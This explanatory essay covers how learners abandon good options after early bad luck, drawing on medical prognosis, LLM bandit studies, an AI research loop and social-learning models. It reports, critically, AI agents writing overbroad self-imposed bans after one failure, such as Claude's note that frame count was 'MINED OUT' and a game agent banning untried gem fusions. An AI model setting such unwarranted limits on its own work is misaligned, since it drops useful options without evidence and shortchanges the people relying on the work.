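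Waiting gives slower patients time to wake, but practice often falls short of such rules. Elmer and colleagues cite research suggesting that most American patients die after cardiac arrest before doctors can estimate their outcome reliably. *Use of Prognostication Instruments in Prognostication Procedures of Postanoxic Coma Patients* reports German hospital data in which about a third of patients with an uncertain prognosis had early limits on their treatment. The slowest quarter of Elmer's recovering patients woke after more than 72 hours, so even the 72-hour rule protects them only if the tests that follow are accurate.

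The German paper cites a large study in which no patient recovered after any two kinds of test had indicated a poor prognosis. This would be strong evidence that the tests work if doctors continued to treat those patients. But if doctors withdrew life support, the result could have the same cause as the 100% in the first table.

Studies from places where law or custom discourages withdrawing treatment can provide that kind of evidence. Elmer and colleagues cite several, including a test of the European prognosis guidelines by the Korean Hypothermia Network. But they warn that doctors there may still give less intensive treatment to patients they expect to die. Results may also differ between countries because their patients and hospitals differ.

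Expert review can be used anywhere and does not expose any patient to more treatment. But it takes a lot of expert time. Reviewing the 1,431 deaths in Elmer's study took 1,032 hours. It is more useful for identifying doubtful cases than for replacing the missing outcomes, because the experts may share the pessimism that led to the withdrawals.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend testing a new prediction model in a trial that randomly gives some caregivers access to it and compares the outcomes of all patients in both groups. If the model leads doctors to give up on patients too early, more patients should die in the group with access, even though nobody can say which of them would have lived. But such a trial measures only what the model adds to existing practice. If doctors wrongly give up on the same patients with or without the model, the two groups will have the same results, and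 the trial will not reveal the mistake.

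## Language model agents choosing between two options

Researchers can put a language model agent through the same choice hundreds of times, whereas doctors cannot treat the same patient twice to see whether another decision would have ended better. Because the researchers set the odds, they know which option is better, so they can test directly whether such agents give up on good options too soon.

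In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?*, Choi, Li and colleagues (2026) gave an agent simple arithmetic questions that it was not allowed to answer itself. It had to pass each question to one of two simulated peers. Peer A was right 60% of the time and Peer B 50%. Before each choice, the agent saw how often it had asked each peer and how many answers had been correct. Each model completed 30 runs of 50 questions.

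The models were Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-5. All three tended to settle on one peer within the first few questions and stay there. In most runs, nearly every question went to the same peer, which was Peer A in some runs and Peer B in others. An upper confidence bound (UCB) rule, like the one in the résumé study, mostly chose Peer A but kept checking Peer B. GPT-5 explored somewhat more than the other two, but it also often settled early.

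Ending up with Peer B is weak evidence of bad exploration in this game, because 50 questions are too few to reliably tell a peer that is right 60% of the time from one that is right 50% of the time. Even if an agent asked each peer 25 questions, Peer B would be ahead about 20% of the time. The mistake also does little harm, since Peer B would answer about 25 of the 50 questions correctly and Peer A about 30. How early the models stopped checking is better evidence of bad exploration.

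Bad luck alone could produce some of these runs. Suppose an agent asks each peer one question and then follows the greedy rule. There is a 20% chance (0.4 × 0.5) that Peer A gets its question wrong and Peer B gets its question right. Peer A's success rate is then 0% and Peer B's always stays above 0%, so the agent never asks Peer A again. Choi and colleagues prove that in some games of this kind the greedy rule's expected loss grows in proportion to the number of rounds. The expected loss under their own exploring rule grows only slightly faster than the square root of that number.

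### Asking for exploration and calculating it

The prompt in this game already encouraged exploration with an instruction to consider how often the model had tried each peer, because one with very few attempts might be "underexplored". To test other aids, Choi and colleagues gave Qwen either the UCB formula or the finished UCB scores from a calculator. In this version, the peers were right 60% and 40% of the time. The table shows how often the worse peer received most of the last ten questions.

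| Who chose the peer | Runs that ended with the worse peer |
|---|---|
| Qwen with the ordinary prompt | 50% |
| Qwen with the UCB formula | 23.3% |
| Qwen with calculated UCB scores | 0% |
| The UCB rule without a language model | 0% |

An agent that picked a peer at random at the start and never switched would also end with the worse peer in 50% of runs. A greedy rule that first tried each peer once would do so in roughly 30%. By this measure, Qwen did no better with the ordinary prompt than if it had ignored the results. It could follow an exploration rule when something else did the arithmetic, but not reliably when it had only the formula.

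This comparison covers one small model, so it does not show that GPT-5 would need a calculator. Model size may matter. *Semantic Bandits* (2026) first tried models with 8 billion parameters but dropped them because they explored too little. Its model with 14 billion parameters performed about as well as the one with 32 billion.

Choi and colleagues saw similar behavior when real models consulted one another. In a test with graduate-level science questions, GPT-5 worked alongside three much smaller models and consulted the same one, Qwen2.5-7B, in 294 of 297 rounds. In another test, ten copies of Qwen each held a different passage of text, and only two of the passages helped answer the question. The researchers redistributed the passages for every question, so no peer was always worth asking. Agents prompted to explore still often kept to one peer, and did worse than agents that chose peers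 at random. A program that chose peers with a form of UCB did better than both.

### How rewarding good averages teaches early abandonment

One remedy for models that explore badly is to train them on bandit problems. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Greedy Wins*, did this with two sizes of Qwen2.5. Some copies learned from worked examples of UCB calculations. Others learned by reinforcement learning, which strengthens behavior that earns a reward. The reward was the payoff of the chosen option, a score for how close that option was to the best one, or a point for making the same choice as UCB.

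Each trained model then played 64 games of 300 rounds with five options. Chen and colleagues counted suffix failures, runs in which the player never chooses the best option again after some point. Akshay Krishnamurthy and colleagues used this diagnostic for language models in 2024, and *DORA Explorer* (2026) uses a version of it. The table gives results for the larger model and counts games in which the player never chose the best option from round 150 on.

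| Player | Average payoff per round | Choices of the best option | Suffix failures in 64 games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.79 | 63% | 0 |
| Trained on payoffs | 1.01 | 80% | 3 |
| Trained on closeness to the best option | 1.01 | 81% | 4 |
| Trained on worked UCB examples | 1.05 | 81% | 4 |
| Trained to match UCB's choices | 1.05 | 86% | 6 |
| UCB rule | 1.04 | 81% | 3 |
| Greedy rule | 1.01 | 72% | 16 |

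Training raised the average payoff but also led to failures that the untrained model never had. The counts are small, and the UCB rule itself failed in three games. The untrained model avoided these failures without showing good judgment. In the first 50 rounds, it chose the option with the best results so far only 49% of the time, so it kept returning to both good and bad options and earned the least. Denrell and March described the same trade-off for imprecise learners.

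Training that rewards good average results can favor a model that sometimes fails badly. Suppose a careful agent loses 30 points a game by checking doubtful options. A hasty agent loses only 10 points this way, but in one game in ten it drops the best option and loses another 140. Its average loss is 24 points, so the training will favor it. The training games also lasted only 50 rounds, compared with 300 in the test, so losses from a dropped option had less time to build up.

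The model trained to match UCB had the most suffix failures of the trained models, even though it received no reward for payoffs. Chen and colleagues' explanation is that UCB chooses the best-looking option more often as uncertainty shrinks over a game, so a model can earn most of the reward for matching UCB by choosing that option too, without ever learning when to explore.

The model's written reasoning supports this explanation. In 98% of cases it cited a formula that looked like UCB but had a different bonus. With *t* for the current round and *n* for the number of times the agent has tried the option, the two bonuses are:

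**UCB: 0.5 × √(ln t / n)**

**The model's version: 0.5 × √(ln(n + 1) / n)**

For an option tried three times, UCB's bonus is 0.50 in round 20 and 0.69 in round 300. It keeps growing while the option goes unused, so UCB eventually tries the option again. The model's bonus is 0.34 in both rounds because it depends only on *n*, which stops changing when the model stops choosing the option. Three unlucky results can therefore permanently keep a good option ranked below the alternatives.

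That is the hot stove effect written as a formula, and it makes bad luck a likely cause of this model's suffix failures. The number of failures alone could not establish the cause, because a model that settled on its first choice and hardly tried the best option would produce suffix failures too.

### Bad luck or loyalty to an early choice

Guaranteeing later trials would help an agent that bad luck has driven away from good options. It may not help an agent that simply repeats its first choice, because results hardly affect what that agent does.

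Choi and colleagues report how often the models chose each peer but not what they did after a wrong answer. The game with peers that were right 60% and 50% of the time therefore cannot show whether the models were avoiding a peer after wrong answers or staying loyal to one. When Peer A was right only 10% of the time and Peer B 50%, Qwen still often sent nearly all its questions to Peer A. An agent that avoided whatever had gone badly would soon have left Peer A, so those runs look like loyalty. When both peers were right half the time, the models again settled on one of them, which either avoidance or loyalty could explain.

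*Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (Wang, Ward and Zhang, 2026) measured how often models switched after a loss. DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 made 100 choices between two planets that each held gold 25% of the time. Nearly every run began with Planet X, the first one listed. At the least random setting, DeepSeek and Gemini switched after only 3% of losses and GPT-4.1 after 9%. In at least 90% of runs, the model chose the same planet at least 80% of the time.

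These figures suggest that the models tended to stick with one option, but bad luck must also have affected their choices. Gemini almost always started with Planet X, yet 39% of its choices went to Planet Y, and DeepSeek divided its choices about equally overall. The models hardly ever switched after finding gold, so in many runs they must have moved to Planet Y after losses on Planet X and stayed there. This is consistent with the low switching rate, since a run contains about 75 losses and 3% of 75 is only about two switches. The models may have abandoned an option quickly at the start and then stuck with the other, but a rate averaged over the whole run cannot show when the switches happened.

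In a second game, one planet held gold 75% of the time and the other 25%. The models chose the better planet in at least 95% of rounds at the least random setting. But the better planet was also listed first, so sticking with the first option would have looked the same as learning well.

Wang and colleagues made the models answer with a single letter, without any written reasoning. Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026) found in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* that preventing written reasoning can change the result a great deal. Their players had to discover which of four buttons was most likely to show red. The researchers blocked some buttons at random, so players sometimes had to choose a button other than their favorite, and habit could not explain that choice if it followed the evidence.

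GPT-5 chose which button to test almost regardless of earlier test results unless it used extended reasoning, which made its choices follow the evidence much more closely. Across eight models, though, extended reasoning improved the use of evidence in the final answer by 10.9 percentage points and the choice of what to test by only 3.0. The tests had no payoffs, so this game measures how well a player searches for information and cannot show whether disappointing payoffs lead it to avoid an option.

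### Tests of models released in 2026

The newest model in the game with two peers was GPT-5, from August 2025, so that game cannot show how current models behave. In *Lessons from Luck*, Nakayashiki (2026) tested 11 models, including several of the newest, for the first step of the hot stove effect. Many agents now write lessons from completed tasks and read them before the next one. Nakayashiki asked whether one unlucky result with a good tool could end up in such a lesson and turn the agent against the tool.

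Each of 256 invented tasks had two tools that differed only in reliability. In a log of at least 180 past runs per tool, the better one succeeded 80% to 93% of the time and the worse one 50% to 70%. The model read a scripted account of a run in which the better tool had failed by chance, and wrote a lesson from it. A new session of the same model then received the log, the account and the lesson, and chose a tool for the next run.

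With the lesson in memory, the models chose the worse tool 11.6% of the time, compared with 0.4% when they saw an irrelevant note. A lucky success with the worse tool had no comparable effect, as the models then chose it 0.4% of the time with the lesson and 0.3% with the irrelevant note.

Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never switched to the worse tool after the better one failed. In one lesson, Opus wrote that "one failure is expected variance". Six other models showed a clear effect. The table shows four of them, along with two changes to the instructions for writing lessons. The first was an instruction to judge the decision by what was known beforehand. The second used the same instructions after successes and failures, and allowed the model to write that nothing needed to change.

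| Choices of the worse tool after the better one failed | Ordinary lesson | Told to judge the decision | Allowed to recommend no change | Irrelevant note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 11 models | 11.6% | 7.5% | 3.1% | 0.4% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 39.1% | 33.1% | 6.6% | 4.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 27.7% | 16.0% | 3.1% | 0.0% |
| Mistral Large 4 | 16.9% | 18.4% | 15.2% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 12.5% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% |

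Some of these switches were defensible because, in half of the tasks, nothing in the log ruled out that a recent failure meant the tool was out of order. Most of the effect came from those tasks. In the other half, the log included a statement that failures were independent, and the lesson's effect was about 4 percentage points.

This design separates the effect of bad luck from loyalty to an earlier choice better than the others do. Nakayashiki scripted the first choice and assigned its result. Loyalty to that choice would have kept the models using the better tool. The experiment shows that bad luck can lead some current models to reject a good option, but because it ended after the next choice, it doesn't show whether they would keep avoiding it.

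Two other studies of 2026 models are about different problems. In *Explore or Confirm?* (Karim and Keon, 2026), five models each had 60 noisy measurements to find the best of many protein-like candidates. Claude Opus 4.7 used 75% of its measurements to retest candidates, and two models from 2025 used more than 90%. Two simple scripted strategies used 24% and 38% and found better candidates. GPT-6.1 Sol was close to that range at 44%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro, at 14%, often relied on a single measurement. The three models that retested most did so less when the researchers gave them a list of untried candidates. Their main difficulty was thinking of new candidates to test, so they missed good ones they had never tried.

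In *Same Winners, Different Success Rates*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined how agents based on three GPT-5.6 models recover from failed tasks. The researchers decided whether each agent would retry, check its work or hand over to a replacement, so the agents had no opportunity to abandon a good method. But they also calculated that when two actions differ in success rate by 6 percentage points, a cautious statistical test identifies the better one less than 0.1% of the time, even after 512 attempts at each. An agent that drops a method after one or two failures therefore has almost no evidence that the alternative is better.

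The early lock-in that Choi and colleagues found in GPT-5 has therefore not been confirmed in models released in 2026. To test for it, researchers would need to combine the two designs by deciding at random whether the better peer gets its first few answers wrong, then letting a current model make the next 50 choices itself.

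## An AI research loop that ruled out a useful design

In the tests with two peers or two tools, a bad choice led to slightly fewer correct answers. Language models now also do research, where they choose among ideas for improving a system. Dropping a good idea early can affect every later version of the system.

In *VHarness-SRSI*, Lin, Dong and colleagues (2026) studied a research loop of this kind in a project at Meta. A small video model, Qwen3-VL-8B, answered multiple-choice questions about videos. The model stayed the same while Claude Opus 5, a language model from Anthropic, repeatedly rewrote its harness. The harness is the code around the model that decides which frames (still images) it sees, which tools it can use and how its outputs become an answer.

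In each round, Claude wrote three new designs, and the loop scored each once on the same 450 questions from the Video-MME benchmark. The design with the highest score so far was the champion. After 50 rounds, the researchers tested the final champion on 2,250 questions that the loop had never used.

The loop could find good designs. In one run, the best score on the 450 questions rose from 66.2% to 74.7%. That design scored 68.4% on the unseen questions, matching the best version of a leading hand-built method, and it used 38 frames per question instead of 62.

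### One note about video frames

Most runs started from designs that showed the model 16 frames. In round 8 of one run, Claude tried 32 frames, and the new design got ten fewer questions right than the champion. Claude wrote in its notes that frame count was "MINED OUT" and told itself not to propose it again. No later design in that run used more than 16 frames.

In another run with the same settings, a design with more frames beat the champion by ten questions. Claude kept using more frames as an option, and later champions used 25 to 30. This run reached 67.3% on the unseen questions, compared with 64.8% for the run in which Claude had ruled that option out.

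A loss by ten questions is weak evidence. Its reported margin of error implies that about 50 answers changed, 20 for the better and 30 for the worse. A fair coin tossed 50 times gives 20 heads or fewer about 10% of the time. Lin and colleagues estimate that the rejected change still had a 29% chance of being an improvement after this loss.

An appendix to the paper shows that the two trials were less alike than this account suggests. The winning design used only 18.3 frames, and the same run also tried 33.9 frames and lost by 12 questions. Roughly doubling the number of frames therefore failed in both runs. In the first run, Claude mistakenly treated one failed doubling as evidence against any increase.

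The extra frames probably did not cause the win either, since 18.3 frames is only 14% more than 16. The loop's rules required every new design to change how the harness worked, not just a number, so both results may be partly due to other changes.

The first run's score on the 450 questions kept rising, so nobody who saw only that run would have suspected a mistake. Another trial with more frames would have used one of about 150 evaluations.

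### How much the extra frames were worth

Lin and colleagues compared 12 runs in which Claude could change how the harness chose frames. The six runs whose final design used clearly more than 16 frames averaged 67.6% on the unseen questions, and the other six averaged 64.9%.

The gap is unlikely to be due to chance, but extra frames may not explain most of it. The researchers estimated from 491 designs with results on unseen questions that doubling the number of frames adds about 0.65 percentage points. At that rate, going from 16 frames to between 25 and 30 would add about half a point, but the two runs described above differed by 2.5 points.

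The 12 runs also differed in how many parts of the harness Claude could change, and one run started from a stronger design with 32 frames. The gap remained when the researchers left that run out. More frames may have made other improvements possible, or runs that were going well may have been more likely to add frames. The comparison cannot separate these explanations because the number of frames was not assigned at random.

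### A one-question difference

The note about frames was an extreme case of a general pattern. Lin and colleagues checked whether Claude later built on each of 2,229 designs from 14 runs.

| Result against the champion on the 450 questions | Share of designs that Claude built on |
|---|---|
| Lost by one question | 7.0% |
| Won by one question | 68.5% |
| All ties and losses | 7.6% |
| All wins | 77% |

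Claude was about ten times as likely to build on a design that beat the champion by one question as on one that lost by one question, although the two results are almost the same evidence. A design's chance of beating the champion on unseen questions rose much more gradually with its score, reaching 50% for designs that had narrowly lost.

Of the tied or losing designs that the researchers also tested on unseen questions, 37% beat the champion there. Claude dropped 93% of these and 96% of those that did worse there, so it hardly distinguished between the two groups. In 30 runs on another video benchmark, LongVideoBench, 33% of such designs beat the champion on unseen questions.

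The 37% figure may be too high, because the researchers tested every design in only three of the 14 runs. In the rest they tested mostly the better ones, and some designs may have won on the unseen questions by luck. The other 63% did not beat the champion, so building mainly on winners was sensible. The weakness was that Claude almost never gave a losing design a second chance, even though a single early result was poor evidence of a design's quality. In the first ten rounds, only 8% of the variation in results reflected real differences in quality.

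### The advantage of a lucky champion

A new design can lose because it was unlucky or because the champion was lucky. Suppose three equally good designs would each average 300 correct answers out of 450, but by chance they score 294, 300 and 306. The one that scored 306 becomes the champion. A better design that would average 303 then loses by three questions, even if it scores exactly its average.

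Champion inflation is the average amount by which luck raises the champion's score. It arises because the loop picks the design with the highest score, and high scores tend to include good luck. Lin and colleagues estimated it by comparing results on the 450 questions with results on unseen ones. New designs did about 1 percentage point better against the champion on the unseen questions. One point is four or five of the 450 questions, so a design that ties with the champion on those 450 is more likely than not to be better.

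The estimate may include overfitting as well as luck. Claude could look at the 450 questions and videos, so it could fit designs to them in ways that did not help elsewhere. If the champion was overfitted more than its challengers were, that would add to the measured inflation.

Further trials usually correct an overestimate, but this loop never scored a design twice. Scoring it again on the same 450 questions would not have helped, because the video model would have given the same answers. The luck came from which questions the researchers drew, so only new questions could expose it.

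In the run that ruled out using more frames, Claude also stuck with an early success for too long, despite repeated evidence that the idea had little more to offer. In round 5, a design that sorted the frames a second time by relevance won by four questions. All 105 later designs were variants of it, and 96% of them failed to beat the champion. The four that succeeded raised the score on the 450 questions by 2.4 points but raised the score on the unseen questions by only 0.04.

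In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) also found champion inflation when language models rewrote their own instructions. After 11 to 20 rounds, the champion's score was inflated by 13.6 points when the loop reused 16 questions and by 1.7 points when it reused 256, because luck affects scores more when there are fewer questions.

### The chance of losing a good direction

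Lin and colleagues combined these pieces in a formula for the chance that the loop permanently drops a direction (a kind of change, such as using more frames) that would have helped.

**P = Φ((ω − Δ) / σ) × (1 − ρ)**

| Symbol | Meaning | Value for more frames |
|---|---|---|
| Δ (delta) | True advantage of the direction over the champion | 0.65 points |
| ω (omega) | Champion inflation | 1.01 points |
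| σ (sigma) | Standard deviation of luck in an early comparison | 1.65 points |
| ρ (rho) | Chance that a direction gets another trial after a tie or loss | 0.076 |

Φ (phi) gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. The formula follows from three steps:

1. The first trial's result is the true advantage minus champion inflation plus luck, or Δ − ω + luck. With these values, that is −0.36 points plus luck, so the direction starts behind although it is truly better.
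2. The direction loses if its luck is below +0.36 points. This is 0.22 standard deviations above average, and about 59% of a bell curve lies below that value.
3. After a loss, the loop drops the direction for good with a probability of 1 − 0.076, or 92.4%. Multiplying 59% by 92.4% gives about 54%.

The loop would therefore reject the direction slightly more often than keep it. After a rejection, the one recorded result would average about −1.5 points, although the direction's true value is +0.65. Denrell and March described this bias, and champion inflation makes it larger.

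The same formula gives the effect of changing one part of the loop.

| Change to the loop | Chance of losing the direction |
|---|---|
| None | 54% |
| Remove champion inflation | 32% |
| Give half of all losing directions another trial | 29% |
| Use four times as many questions for every design | 40% |
| Halve the luck in comparisons but leave champion inflation as it is | 62% |

The result in the last row occurs because the champion's score is inflated by more than the direction's true advantage, so the direction can win only by luck. Measuring new designs more precisely reduces that luck and makes matters worse, unless somebody also corrects the champion's score. Using more questions for every design does both.

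A larger advantage makes the loop less likely to lose a useful direction, but with the other values unchanged, it would still lose one worth 2 points about 25% of the time.

Six of the 12 runs (50%) never moved beyond about 16 frames, close to the predicted 54%. But with only 12 runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 25% to 75%. That range includes the 32% expected without champion inflation, so the count does not show that inflation contributed. The count is also not an independent test of the formula, because the researchers estimated the formula's inputs largely from the same runs.

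The formula also simplifies what happened. It assumes a single first trial for each direction, but the run that kept adding frames had one failure and one success. It counts later trials as new evidence, but the loop used the same 450 questions every time.

### How written notes prolong avoidance

Claude started each round in a new session. It could read the scores and code of earlier designs and its own notes, which grew to as much as 160 kilobytes in a run. If Claude had noted only that one 32-frame design lost by ten questions, a later session would have been free to try 20 frames. Instead, it wrote down a conclusion about every frame count, and each new session loaded that note automatically.

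In the formula, such a note reduces ρ to about zero. This raises the chance of losing the direction only from 54% to 59%, because the loop rarely retried directions that had lost anyway. Lin and colleagues did not run the loop without notes, so their results do not show how much the notes added to the avoidance.

Evidence from other tasks makes it more plausible that notes have an effect. In Nakayashiki's experiment, a written lesson from one unlucky failure could lead some models to avoid the better tool in their next choice. In *CaliMem*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) followed agents over many choices as they searched for the best data to train a biological model.

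One of these agents had been keeping only the examples that passed a confidence filter. When it also rebalanced the data by changing how many examples came from each class, the score fell from 0.860 to 0.853. The agent had tested rebalancing only in combination with the filter, but it wrote that rebalancing does not help and, because of that claim, did not try it again.

Their remedy is to make the agent predict each trial's result before running it, then compare the prediction with the result. In the paper's illustration, the agent expects a gain of 0.01 and sees a loss of 0.007. The surprise leads it to suspect the filter and keep rebalancing as an option. The researchers adapted this part of the illustration from another run, so it does not directly compare two agents facing the same failure. Predictions may help an agent write narrower conclusions, but it cannot determine from them whether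 a single bad result was luck.

*Learn2Play Bench* (2026) includes a similar case from a game in which players fuse gems. An agent based on Claude Opus 5 tried one fusion, jade with opal, and got worthless slag. The agent's instructions for a later game banned all second- and third-tier fusions, including combinations it had never tried. The agent scored 46, 81, 83, 83 and 83. This is a single case, and nobody tested whether the ban kept the score from rising further.

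### Changes that did not help

An obvious remedy is to make the loop explore more widely. Lin and colleagues tried this by suggesting which earlier designs Claude should build on. One version suggested the champion, another chose designs at random, and a third used a UCB rule that favored less explored families of designs.

The suggestions changed the search as intended. The champion was the basis for 47% of new designs with the first version, 30% with UCB and 8% with random suggestions. Yet the final designs' scores on unseen questions differed by at most half a percentage point. Each new design was still compared with the same champion's inflated score on the same questions, and one loss could still end work on a direction.

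Stricter standards for replacing the champion can do harm. Hu and Tang tried accepting a change only if its advantage was statistically significant. On a task of sorting questions by type, the final gains were 7 to 12 points smaller than when the loop accepted any improvement. The stricter rule guards against pursuit errors, but it rejects many real improvements that are too small to prove with a few questions.

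### Planned trials and their effect

Lin and colleagues then built a revised loop that reserves some trials in advance. It begins with a warm-up of eight to ten rounds, each with five new designs. Claude chooses three freely. For the fourth, it removes one component, such as frame retrieval or memory, from the champion. For the fifth, it roughly doubles or halves the use of one component.

The loop runs these last two trials regardless of earlier results, mainly to measure. Claude's instructions for the removal trial include the line "You are not trying to make this candidate win." If a component still has too little evidence after the warm-up, the loop marks it as underexplored instead of discarding it. The loop then gives each of about seven directions, including the number of frames, at least three trials before it drops any of them.

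To measure the effect of the planned trials, the researchers ran the revised loop three times with them and three times with five free choices per round. Everything else stayed the same.

| Average of three runs on Video-MME | With planned trials | Free choices only |
|---|---|---|
| Warm-up designs that removed a component | 11.7 | 4.3 |
| Final score on the 450 questions | 75.0% | 73.8% |
| Final score on unseen questions | 70.1% | 67.3% |
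| Frames per question in the final design | 106 | 77 |

All three runs with planned trials beat all three without them on unseen questions. If the trials made no difference, this result would occur by chance 5% of the time. The designs from runs with planned trials also used more frames, but they still scored about 2 points higher after adjusting for that. With six runs, the size of the effect is less certain than its direction.

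The planned trials lowered scores at first. After six rounds of warm-up, the runs with free choices were ahead by about 2 points on the 450 questions. Someone who compared the two versions at that stage would have abandoned the planned trials.

The whole revised loop beat the original on all four video benchmarks, raising the average score on unseen questions from 54.8 to 58.2. Several changes contributed to this:

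- The revised loop hides the questions and videos from Claude, so that Claude cannot fit designs to them. On LongVideoBench, making only this change to the original loop raised accuracy on unseen questions from 65.4% to 66.9%. The full revised loop reached 67.3%.
- It develops components separately before combining them, which puts more trials behind each decision.
- Its final designs usually show the model more frames. When the researchers limited them to the number of frames that the original loop's designs used, the average gain fell from 3.4 points to 1.7.

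In four of 12 runs across these benchmarks, the original loop never moved clearly beyond the starting number of frames. This happened in none of the revised loop's 12 runs. If this were equally likely in both loops, all four cases would come from the original loop about 5% of the time.

Lin and colleagues credit the planned trials for this difference, but their comparison casts doubt on that. The three runs with free choices also went well beyond 16 frames, reaching 44 to 65 by the end of the warm-up and 63 to 86 in the final designs. Some other part of the revised loop must have been enough to produce that increase. The planned trials are a better-supported explanation for the higher accuracy than for the larger number of frames.

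All of these results come from video tasks. In other tasks, retrying rejected ideas will help little if the loop has rejected few good ones. In Hu and Tang's exploratory runs, only 4% to 39% of rewrites after the first round improved on the champion, and almost none of the later ones did. In the one setting where they drew new questions every round, so that luck in one round didn't carry over to the next, the final result was no better.

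## One assistant advising many people

In the research loop, Claude's mistaken note about video frames affected only one project. When millions of people consult the same assistant about jobs, places, products or treatments, a mistaken warning can turn all of them away from the same option, including those whose good results would have exposed the mistake.

The risk depends on the shared record, meaning the past results used to advise many people. On a review site, this record is the collection of ratings. A chat assistant draws mainly on its training text and the web pages it looks up, so a user's experience affects later advice only if somebody writes about it and that text reaches the assistant.

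### A thousand learners or one record

In the simplest models of social learning, people arrive one at a time, look at everyone's earlier results and take the option that looks best. Trying a doubtful option would mainly help those who come later, so nobody has a reason to do it. Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins (2026), in *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes*, point out that together these people behave like a single learner following the greedy rule.

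Suppose one exercise relieves a bout of back pain 60% of the time and another 50% of the time, and the record contains one trial of each. As with the greedy agent choosing between two peers, there is a 20% chance that the better exercise fails and the worse one works. If that happens, everyone who follows the record permanently avoids the better exercise.

The table compares this with 1,000 people who each try both exercises once and never share their results.

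| First trials | Chance | 1,000 separate learners | 1,000 people with one record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better one fails, worse one works | 20% | About 200 settle on the worse one | All settle on the worse one |
| Better one works, worse one fails | 30% | About 300 settle on the better one | All settle on the better one |
| Both work or both fail | 50% | About 500 have no favorite yet | Nobody has a favorite yet |

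All three rows happen at once with separate learners, but only one happens with a shared record. Either way, an average of 200 people are stuck with the worse exercise after these first trials, so sharing a record does not by itself make the mistake more common, but it does make it harder to discover. Among the separate learners, at least 300 people go on using the better exercise, and anyone who compared their results with the other group's would see that it works more often. When the shared record is wrong, nobody is still using the better exercise, so there are no results to compare.

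In *Bandit Social Learning* (2023), either people keep choosing an option and their estimate of it approaches the truth, or at some point they stop getting new information about it. According to Banihashem and colleagues, that earlier work proved that the second outcome remains a substantial risk even when the record starts with many trials, and when people are somewhat more optimistic or pessimistic than the evidence justifies.

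### Users who try more than once

Many people make several choices in a row. Someone who wants an assistant to write her CV may try three prompts, and what she learns from the first can help her with the other two, so she has a selfish reason to explore. Banihashem and colleagues asked whether this small amount of exploration by each user is enough in total when each user sees the results of all earlier users.

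In an easy case, there are two options, each gives the same result every time, and each user has two tries and cares only about the better result. The first user will try both options, and everyone after her will know which is best.

When luck affects the results, the users' own exploration is not enough. Banihashem and colleagues prove that, for any fixed number of tries per user, there is some chance that the users will give up on the better of two options after a limited number of trials. This holds whether users care about the total of their results, the best one or the worst one. The proof applies to practically any pair of options that differ in quality, but it does not show that the chance is large.

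The avoidance persists because of the kind of impatience that makes a learner quit early. A user with three tries can apply what she learns from the first to only two more, so once an option's record is bad enough, she won't use any of her tries on it. The next user sees the same record, also has three tries, and makes the same decision.

The model also assumes that choosing an option takes a little time or effort and that users know only what is in the record. It doesn't cover someone whose sister recommends the neglected exercise. Banihashem and colleagues say that the case where people see only part of the record is an important open question.

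They contrast their users with people who face the same choice forever and watch one another's results. They write that such people cannot fail in this way because each could find the best option alone. Finding it alone requires patience as well as a long life. As the earlier example of the good and bad options showed, a learner who discounts future payoffs can rightly give up a good option permanently.

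### What pooling can and cannot correct

A record with only two results is an extreme case. Pooling many people's experience usually corrects for bad luck, as it would have for the retail managers who judged Black applicants by their own first few hires. If the record starts with 500 trials of each exercise, the worse exercise has the better results less than once in a thousand times.

But pooling helps only if the record is accurate. Suppose it misses a quarter of the better exercise's successes, perhaps because people whose pain has gone don't bother to report it. That exercise then appears to work 45% of the time instead of 60%, so it looks worse than the other, which works 50% of the time. The table shows the approximate chance that the worse exercise leads in each kind of record.

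| Trials of each exercise | Accurate record | Record that misses a quarter of the better one's successes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 28% |
| 25 | 20% | 58% |
| 100 | 7% | 74% |
| 500 | Less than 0.1% | 94% |

(The accurate record does no better with 25 trials than with one because half of all single trials end in a tie, and ties become rarer as results accumulate.)

Luck raises some results and lowers others, so its effect on the average shrinks as the record grows. A bias shifts all the results in the same direction, so adding more of them doesn't reduce it. A larger record therefore makes an unbiased comparison more reliable, but it makes a biased one more likely to mislead, and anyone who judged a biased record by its size would trust it more as it grew.

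Records can be biased in many ways. A job may have a poor reputation because an earlier employer treated its workers badly. One person's story about a clinic may appear on 500 websites, which looks like a lot of evidence but is still one case. A death after doctors withdrew treatment may count as evidence that the treatment would have failed. Correcting such errors requires collecting results differently, such as by calling everyone who tried an exercise instead of waiting for them to report.

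Pooling also works less well when options are close. If the two exercises worked 51% and 50% of the time, the worse one would still lead after 500 trials each about 36% of the time. Recommending it would lower each user's chance of success by only one percentage point, but if a million users each tried it once, there would be about 10,000 fewer successes.

### Exploration from differences between users

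Suppose an assistant advises people on whether to move to a lively town or stay in a quiet one. The right answer depends on the person, so even an assistant that always recommends what looks best will recommend each option to some people. It can therefore learn about both without anyone having to take the option that looks worse for them.

*Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits* (Bastani, Bayati and Khosravi, 2017) gives a condition under which this is enough. In contextual bandit problems, the learner sees some facts about each person before choosing an option for them. The condition, called covariate diversity, requires people to differ so much that each option looks best for some of them, whatever the learner currently believes. The people who get an option must also vary enough to show how its value depends on the person.

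Under this condition and some standard technical assumptions, Bastani and colleagues prove that the greedy rule learns which of two options suits each person. Its total expected loss grows only with the logarithm of the number of people, and no other rule can improve on that rate. *Greedy Algorithm almost Dominates in Smoothed Contextual Bandits* (2020) shows that, when the data are diverse enough, the greedy rule nearly matches the best rate any algorithm could achieve on the same problem. Bastani and colleagues also cite tests by Bietti and colleagues on 524 public datasets, in which the greedy rule did better than a wide range of other algorithms on more than 400.

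The example of the two towns shows where free exploration stops. Let x be a person's taste for bustle, spread evenly from −1 to +1. The quiet town is worth 0 to everyone, and the lively one is worth:

**Value of the lively town = general appeal + 2x**

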